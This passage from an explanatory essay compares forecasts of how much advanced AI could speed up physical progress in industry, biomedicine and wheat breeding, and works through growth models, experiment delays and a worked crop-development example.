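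That covers only three or four doublings. Further growth would depend on new kinds of consumption, or on competition. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two countries start at the same size, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. Fear of such a rival could keep governments investing long after their citizens had enough, although much of the output might then be weapons.

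The summary of Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview with Binder, describes annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. His data include American firms' 2017 spending on regulatory compliance. But the main calculation allows about a year to construct a building, and the version with improved methods omits permit times, although permits can delay a transmission line for years.

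Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out without stopping it, because robot factories could move to any state or country that allowed them, and other places would fear falling behind. This is plausible for factories but less convincing for products that need approval where they are used. GM wheat developed in a permissive country, for example, would still need European approval before it could be sold in Europe.

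Even a sound calculation of what is possible is little guide to what will happen, a criticism Grilo (2026) makes of Binder's work in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, one participant doubts that growth models work so far outside historical experience, where a harmless simplification can become a decisive error. Tamay Besiroglu replies that growth has accelerated before, since economies now grow much faster than they did before the Industrial Revolution. That precedent makes another acceleration easier to believe, but it does not show that one would produce a doubling every year. The chip problem is an example of a simplification that could matter.

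### Waits that more factories cannot shorten

If all these doubts prove unfounded and industry does double every year, robots would soon relieve shortages of turbines, laboratories and technicians. They could also run in parallel many experiments that researchers now run one after another.

But fast growth does not imply fast research. With one harvest a year, seed growers can multiply wheat 40-fold, an average of one doubling every ten weeks. The quantity grows quickly because each plant produces many others, but breeders still have to wait for each generation.

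Binder's assumptions reflect this difference. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he assumes that AI could cut most production cycles to a third of their present length, but those in farming and forestry by only about 20%. He leaves some processes unchanged, including two weeks for precast concrete to cure and 30 to 60 days to grow cells for certain medicines. For forestry, he counts only the 90 days it takes to harvest and mill existing trees. Allowing a full year instead changes the growth rates of his economy with a mix of old and new methods by 0.15 to 0.45 per year, a noticeable share of a central estimate between 1 and 2. Food crops probably affect the result much less, because robots don't need food, so his growth rate is a poor guide to how soon better wheat would be available.

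Much larger indoor facilities could still replace some seasons of field trials. Lighting a hectare of wheat as brightly as summer sunlight would take roughly 1.5 megawatts on average. Lighting forty hectares, each with the weather of a different year, would take about 60 megawatts, less than many data centres use. Under the variance formula for German wheat trials, testing over forty seasons instead of one would cut the genotype-by-year term from 3.16 to 0.08. Nobody does this now because the halls would need deep soil, realistic wind and rain, and the right pests. Cheap robots and energy might make it practical, letting breeders test a variety against forty years of weather in the time it takes to grow one crop.

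Automated industry could not test a crop against a fungus that has yet to evolve. More orchards would let a breeder taste more apples, but they would not make a seedling fruit sooner. Similarly, ten copies of the neutron source in Granada would let researchers test ten times as many samples of fusion materials, but each sample would take just as long to build up its radiation dose.

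## How forecasters estimate the gap between digital and physical progress

Forecasters who expect AI to outthink humans soon can still disagree by decades about when farms, factories and power stations will change. Their forecasts are easier to compare if we look at how capable they expect AI to be, which physical delays they include, how large a speed-up they predict and what evidence they give for it.

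### Amodei's compressed century

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, contains the best-known forecast. It describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs in millions of copies. This AI has no body, but it can direct people, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei expects it to give biology and medicine 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual pace.

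Amodei does not expect more because five other factors limit progress. The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days to grow, for example, and many experiments have to wait for earlier ones. Scientists may lack data, as particle physicists do today. Some systems are so chaotic that even far greater intelligence could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and ethical rules restrict what people can do, and the laws of physics make some things impossible. Amodei thinks only the laws of physics are absolute, and that AI will gradually find ways round most of these limits, for example by developing tests on cells that replace months of experiments on animals.

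The factor of ten comes from his view of how biology advances. He estimates that more than half of progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR or a better microscope. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing method. Most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

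Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Although both are 100-fold speed-ups, ten years leave time for several rounds of experiments, whereas in a single year almost everything would have to work the first time.

The same reasoning can be roughly applied to other fields by counting the rounds that fit into ten years. Amodei thinks a very effective drug could get through development in about a year, which would allow ten rounds. A ceramics laboratory that needs a day per round could complete more than 3,000. A wheat breeder gets ten summers of field results. Builders who matched the three-year construction time at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa could finish three large reactors one after another. An apple breeder, who first samples the fruit of a cross in its sixth year, would complete one generation and be partway through the second.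 Amodei hopes for a second Green Revolution but doesn't estimate how much faster crop development could become.

His forecast is an informed guess, as he says. He has worked as a biologist, but he also runs a company that sells AI. Nobody has yet measured how much faster a field makes major discoveries when it has far more talent.

Some critics think he underrates what greater intelligence could do. They see no reason for AI to stop improving once it is slightly smarter than the best people. AI could soon put more thought into a single problem than humanity ever has, and they doubt anyone can be confident that a given delay would remain. He argues that new tools drive progress in biology, and they reply that AI might also invent tools that speed up experiments everywhere, such as very capable robots or molecular machines.

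Amodei responds in a footnote that AI will probably help create smarter AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because other factors will then limit progress. The critics have a good case where researchers could answer the same question with a different experiment, but a weaker one where the product itself has to grow or age.

Blekhman, by contrast, criticises Amodei as too optimistic in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. He argues that AI speeds up reading, analysis and forming hypotheses, which rarely hold up biomedical research. Scientists wait 12 to 18 months for a grant, months for ethical approval and years to recruit patients. If reading and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, Amdahl's law caps the time saved at 5%.

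Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco start-up that claims to get from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. The example supports Blekhman's point that better software alone does little, but it also shows how much time reorganisation can save. Amodei assumes that AI would run the whole laboratory, in which case it could presumably plan the reorganisation too.

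### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a broader forecast. They think that once AI matches human researchers, the world will more likely than not make a century's worth of technological progress within ten years. Unlike Amodei, they use a growth model:

g = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here g is the yearly growth of technology, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 reflects duplication, since researchers working at the same time often do the same work. The exponent −2.4 means each advance takes more effort than the last.

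Research effort now grows by about 4% a year, which in this model produces steady technological growth of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. For technology to advance ten times as fast, research effort must first increase 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace as further advances get harder. After ten years, research effort would be about 620 times its starting level.

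MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply far more than that. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which would bring more than 300 years of progress. Critics reply that the trends behind such figures depend on one another. If algorithms stopped improving, for instance, companies would probably also spend less on computing.

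So far the model treats all research as cognitive work. To include experiments, the two authors use their elasticity of 1 and their weight of 0.7 for cognitive work. If the number of experiments stayed fixed, cognitive work would have to grow about 9,800-fold instead of 620-fold. They allow for a 10,000-fold increase, and the growth in their conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger than that.

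The conclusion depends heavily on that elasticity. If it were 0.5, unlimited thinking could raise research effort only 3.3-fold, far short of 620-fold. To make up the difference, laboratories, test plots and other physical inputs would have to grow about 190-fold, doubling every 16 months for ten years. That rate is within the range of Binder's estimates for a fully automated economy, so at this elasticity a century of progress in a decade would also need something like an industrial explosion.

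Extra laboratories would not help with experiments that have to run in sequence. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a model suggested by Phil Trammell, in which AI researchers do the easily divided work first and then increasingly have to wait for results. Progress in this model grows with the logarithm of research effort:

g = θ × ln(S)

The constant θ sets how much extra research effort speeds up technology. Each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount, about 1.7 times today's pace, so a ten-million-fold increase makes technology advance about 13 times as fast, before allowing for the rising difficulty of new ideas. The paper concedes that its case is no longer clear under this model. For agriculture, where results arrive once a year, this model, given in a footnote, is probably a better guide than the main calculation.

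The forecasters give three reasons why physical delays should still not prevent a century of technological progress in a decade. The first is that the forecast concerns the average across technologies, so it does not require a century of progress in every field. If nine equally important fields advanced 11 times as fast and wheat breeding did not speed up at all, progress would still be ten times as fast on average. They acknowledge, however, that a field's share of the economy can shrink as it becomes more productive, which gives the slow fields more weight in the average.

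They also expect AI to plan experiments extremely well, using the equivalent of millions of years of research labour if necessary, while people and later robots run many more experiments. AIs could also master many fields at once and train for longer than any human lifetime. Both advantages should reduce the number of rounds a project needs, but they don't shorten each round. They therefore help most where projects now need many rounds because people choose experiments badly.

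### AI 2027 and AI as normal technology

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published AI 2027, a forecast written as a story. It predicts that AI agents will be better than people at virtually every task within two years, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). In one of the story's two endings, superintelligent AI directs the conversion of existing factories, which produce about a million robots a month by the middle of 2028. That would be around 24 times the rate at which factories worldwide now install industrial robots.

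AI 2027 uses the Second World War, when carmakers switched to making tanks and aircraft, as a precedent for rapid industrial conversion. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in 1941 and reached a rate of about one bomber an hour in 1944. The scenario assumes that superintelligent planners could convert factories faster than the fastest wartime conversions. They might well avoid many of the mistakes that slowed Willow Run, but they would also need motors, sensors and chips in quantities that no supplier now makes. This is one path that the scenario's authors find plausible, and the wartime comparison is too loose to establish when it would happen.

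Commentators often contrast AI 2027 with *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a much slower forecast by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *Understanding AI as a social technology* cites the columnist Ezra Klein as one commentator who does this. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control, and reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species.

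In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan explains why he expects AI's effects to take decades. He separates the invention of a method, such as a language model, from the products that companies build with it, their early adoption, and the later changes in how people work. Each stage has its own speed limits. For instance, a model can do well on a test and still be a poor basis for a product.

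The history of electricity supports this view. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained fairly little. The big gains came decades later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Most of that delay came from habit, investment in old equipment and the time people needed to learn, rather than from the physical requirements of electricity.

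In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. He and his colleagues expect AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and the resulting models to be capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's supposed limits irrelevant. If that happens, the history of electricity will be a poor guide, because AI could redesign factories and persuade their owners to pay for the changes, which electric motors could not do.

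But the reply is more convincing for some delays than for others. Very capable AI could do a slow organisation's work or help a new company replace it. A farmer who wants to see a crop variety survive a dry summer still has to wait for a dry summer, unless AI finds other evidence that the farmer trusts as much.

The dispute will also be hard to settle soon. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people who came to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them had probably misunderstood their view. Their forecast is mainly about how people adopt AI, so the quality of one model neither confirms nor refutes it. A better test would be whether companies and public bodies that adopt AI change their procedures much faster than earlier organizations did with computers.

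### A separate estimate for laboratory work

None of these forecasts measures how much AI speeds up physical work. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for medical and biological research in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They divided a project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication, and classed only running experiments as physical. They then collected 20 speed-up factors from 16 publications.

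Most of the factors were either below 3 or above 10. The researchers took the low group as a guide to what present AI could achieve across a whole project, and chose a factor of 2 for both kinds of work. For future AI with advanced robots, they used the high group and chose 100 for cognitive work and 25 for physical work. They also set aside some time that no technology can shorten:

new duration = compressible time / speed-up factor + fixed time

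In one forecasting example, a three-year project has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, three of which are fixed by biology.

| Assumption | Cognitive work | Physical work | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 months | 12 months | 36 months | 1 |
| Both 2 times faster | 12 months | 7.5 months | 19.5 months | 1.8 |
| Only cognitive work faster, by 100 times | 0.2 months | 12 months | 12.2 months | 3 |
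| Cognitive work 100 times faster, physical 25 times | 0.2 months | 3.4 months | 3.6 months | 10 |

In the last row, the three fixed months take up 83% of the project's time, compared with 8% at the start. Even infinitely fast AI and robots could not make the project more than 12 times as fast as it was at the start.

The factor of 25 is the most doubtful number. One of the publications describes a chemistry robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days. A person who needs half a day per experiment would take 344 days, so the robot was about 40 times faster. But it achieved this by handling 16 samples in parallel and working around the clock, while each reaction took its usual time. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that researchers may publish impressive results more readily than disappointing ones.

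Eight senior biomedical researchers judged the speed-up factors against projects of their own, which had taken six years on average. Seven of the eight thought a factor of 25 was too high for running experiments. Seven also thought a factor of 100 was too high for generating hypotheses, as did all seven who answered for designing experiments. They found large speed-ups more believable for ethical approval and for writing papers. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. Eight people are too few to represent a field, but they know from experience how the time on their projects was spent.

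Dividing work into cognitive and physical also hides some of the time spent waiting. The study counts publication as cognitive work, but one of its sources found that peer review took 17 weeks, even though each reviewer spent only about six hours on a round. AI could shorten the six hours, but the 17 weeks will shrink only if journals let AI do the reviewing or change how they use people.

The same formula applies to crops and materials, but the numbers change. Some work on materials could match the factor of 25. One platform in the review heated samples in ten minutes instead of two to six hours, which is 12 to 36 times faster. But if the 12 physical months were all spent on an ageing test, the project would still take 12.2 months with the best AI in the table, only three times as fast as before. A twelve-year wheat programme with ten fixed growing seasons could speed up by a factor of 1.2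 at most.

Wheat breeders can do better than that by changing their methods, for example with speed breeding. Hebenstreit and colleagues left such changes out because they are hard to predict. They therefore estimate what happens when AI speeds up present methods, while Amodei's critics are mostly thinking of methods nobody has invented yet.

### Epoch AI's three steps

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticises most long-range forecasts for considering how capable AI might become but not how hard it would be to develop a particular technology. For example, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has argued that a population of superhuman AI agents could develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. To judge this claim, we need to know what developing these technologies would involve as well as how capable the agents are.

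The organisation proposes three steps. The forecaster first picks a specific technology and defines it concretely, then states assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies exist, how fast they run and which machines they control. Finally, the forecaster works out how much time or equipment such AI would need to create the technology.

Epoch AI disputes the objection that people have already estimated this gap, arguing that most existing work estimates something else. It says economic growth is a poor guide to when a given technology will arrive, and fruit flies show only that physical things can multiply quickly. Engineers have worked out detailed designs for future technologies, but usually without saying what AI would change. Epoch AI knows of only one public example that does both of these things, Binder's design for a short-lived solar power system.

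A second objection is that the future is too uncertain for such exercises to succeed. Epoch AI responds with two examples of successful predictions. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they existed. Epoch AI admits that it chose successes and that the failures might look much worse.

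Both men showed that something was possible, which is easier than predicting how long it will take. Clarke expected crews to live on his relay stations, with rockets bringing supplies. For crops and power stations, people usually know the product is possible and want to know when it will arrive, so the historical examples give less support in those fields.

The last objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI suggests starting with a billion AI systems that match the best human experts. If these could develop a technology within a few years, smarter ones surely could too. If they failed, that would not prove that a superintelligence must fail, but it would show which obstacle the superintelligence has to overcome. People could then argue about that obstacle instead of about intelligence in general.

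### The method applied to drought-tolerant wheat

Developing a new wheat variety is a good test case for the method because breeders know the stages well. The estimate below is only an illustration, because it combines durations from current breeding programmes with untested assumptions about AI.

The technology is a spring wheat that yields 10% more than today's best variety in a dry year and at least as much in a normal one. It counts as finished when regulators have approved it and growers have enough seed to plant 50,000 hectares.

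The AI is as good as the best human breeders, and breeders have as many copies of it as they can use. Robots can do every job in the field and greenhouse, and land and equipment are plentiful. The useful genes already exist in breeding lines, so one well-chosen cross is enough. The AI predicts yield better than current models, but not well enough to replace field trials.

| Stage | Present practice | AI under present rules | AI with faster approval |
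|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing and growing uniform lines | 6 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Breeder's own trials | 5 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Official trials | 3 years | 3 years | None beyond the breeder's own |
| Total | 14 years | 6.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Speed-up | 1 | 2.2 | 4 |

The first stage gets shorter because speed breeding allows up to six generations of spring wheat a year. Breeders could use speed breeding without AI, but robots would make it practical for many more lines. In the second stage, AI chooses better candidates and robots test them at far more sites, including dry sites where they can switch off the irrigation. Testing might then take two seasons instead of five.

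Under current rules, trials take up five of the 6.5 years. Smarter AI would help only if breeders and officials trusted its predictions enough to skip some trial seasons. Regulators could save three years by accepting two seasons of the breeder's results, even if AI did not improve.

At that point, seed supply becomes the limit. Suppose the breeder starts with 100 grams of the new line, sows it thinly enough to harvest 100 times as much, and grows two crops a year by alternating between hemispheres. The first four harvests then yield 10 kilograms, 1 tonne, 100 tonnes and 10,000 tonnes, the last enough to sow about 67,000 hectares. Because the trials can run during these two years, even perfect predictions that made every trial unnecessary would save no time unless growers also multiplied seed faster, for example by growing some of the early generations under lamps.

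The weakest assumption is that one cross is enough. Drought tolerance depends on many genes, and breeders may need several cycles to combine them. Each extra cycle adds about four months if breeders can choose parents from seedling DNA three times a year. Having to measure a new training population in dry fields first would add at least a season. With three extra cycles and one such season, the fastest case would take 5.5 years instead of 3.5.

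### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

Surveys can show how widely people share an expectation only if respondents understand the question in the same way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a survey of AI researchers about a future in which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents considered the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent rated this argument 41 to 60% likely to be broadly correct, much as in earlier surveys.

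This is a considerable probability for such a dramatic change, but the question does not specify which technologies have to improve. Two respondents with the same views might answer 80% and 10% because one was thinking of software and the other of power stations. The survey's respondents are also experts on AI, not on materials or agriculture. Forecasts of the average wheat yield in a given country in 2035, or of the year in which a fusion plant first supplies a grid, would be easier to score and more informative about physical progress.

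The larger forecasts also measure different things:

| Forecast | What becomes faster | When the clock starts | Expected pace | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Biology and medicine | When AI surpasses Nobel Prize winners | About 10 times faster | Judgement based on past discoveries |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Technology on average | When AI matches human researchers | At least 10 times faster | Growth model and trends in AI |
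| AI 2027 | AI, then robot production | 2027 | A million robots a month by mid-2028 | Scenario and wartime industry |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Effects on work and society | Already running | Change over decades | Earlier technologies |
| Hebenstreit and colleagues | A single biomedical project | When very capable AI and robots are in wide use | Up to 10 times faster | 20 published speed-ups |

Some of these forecasts could come true together. For example, AI might match human researchers in 2035, and mathematics, software and drug design might then advance rapidly. The first wheat from an AI-run breeding programme might reach farmers in 2042, with half of them growing it by 2050. In that case, MacAskill and Moorhouse could say that a century of technological progress had happened in a decade, because technology advanced ten times as fast on average, while Narayanan and Kapoor could point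 out that the effects on farming took decades.

Other disagreements are about facts. Amodei and his critics differ over how much more a superintelligence could achieve than a very clever person. Alexander expects self-improving AI within ten years and thinks it would overcome most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Forecasters also make different assumptions about how far better reasoning can replace experiments, and this matters most for crops, materials and energy. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, an elasticity of substitution of 1 lets AI deliver the century of progress without extra laboratories, while an elasticity of 0.5 requires about 190 times as much physical research.

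Researchers could start measuring this now by giving AI planners and human experts the same laboratory and goal, then counting the rounds of experiments and the months each group needs. If better AI keeps reducing the number of rounds, the optimists' assumption will look more reasonable. If the number stops falling while the models keep improving, the remaining rounds are probably necessary, and their length will determine how fast research progresses.
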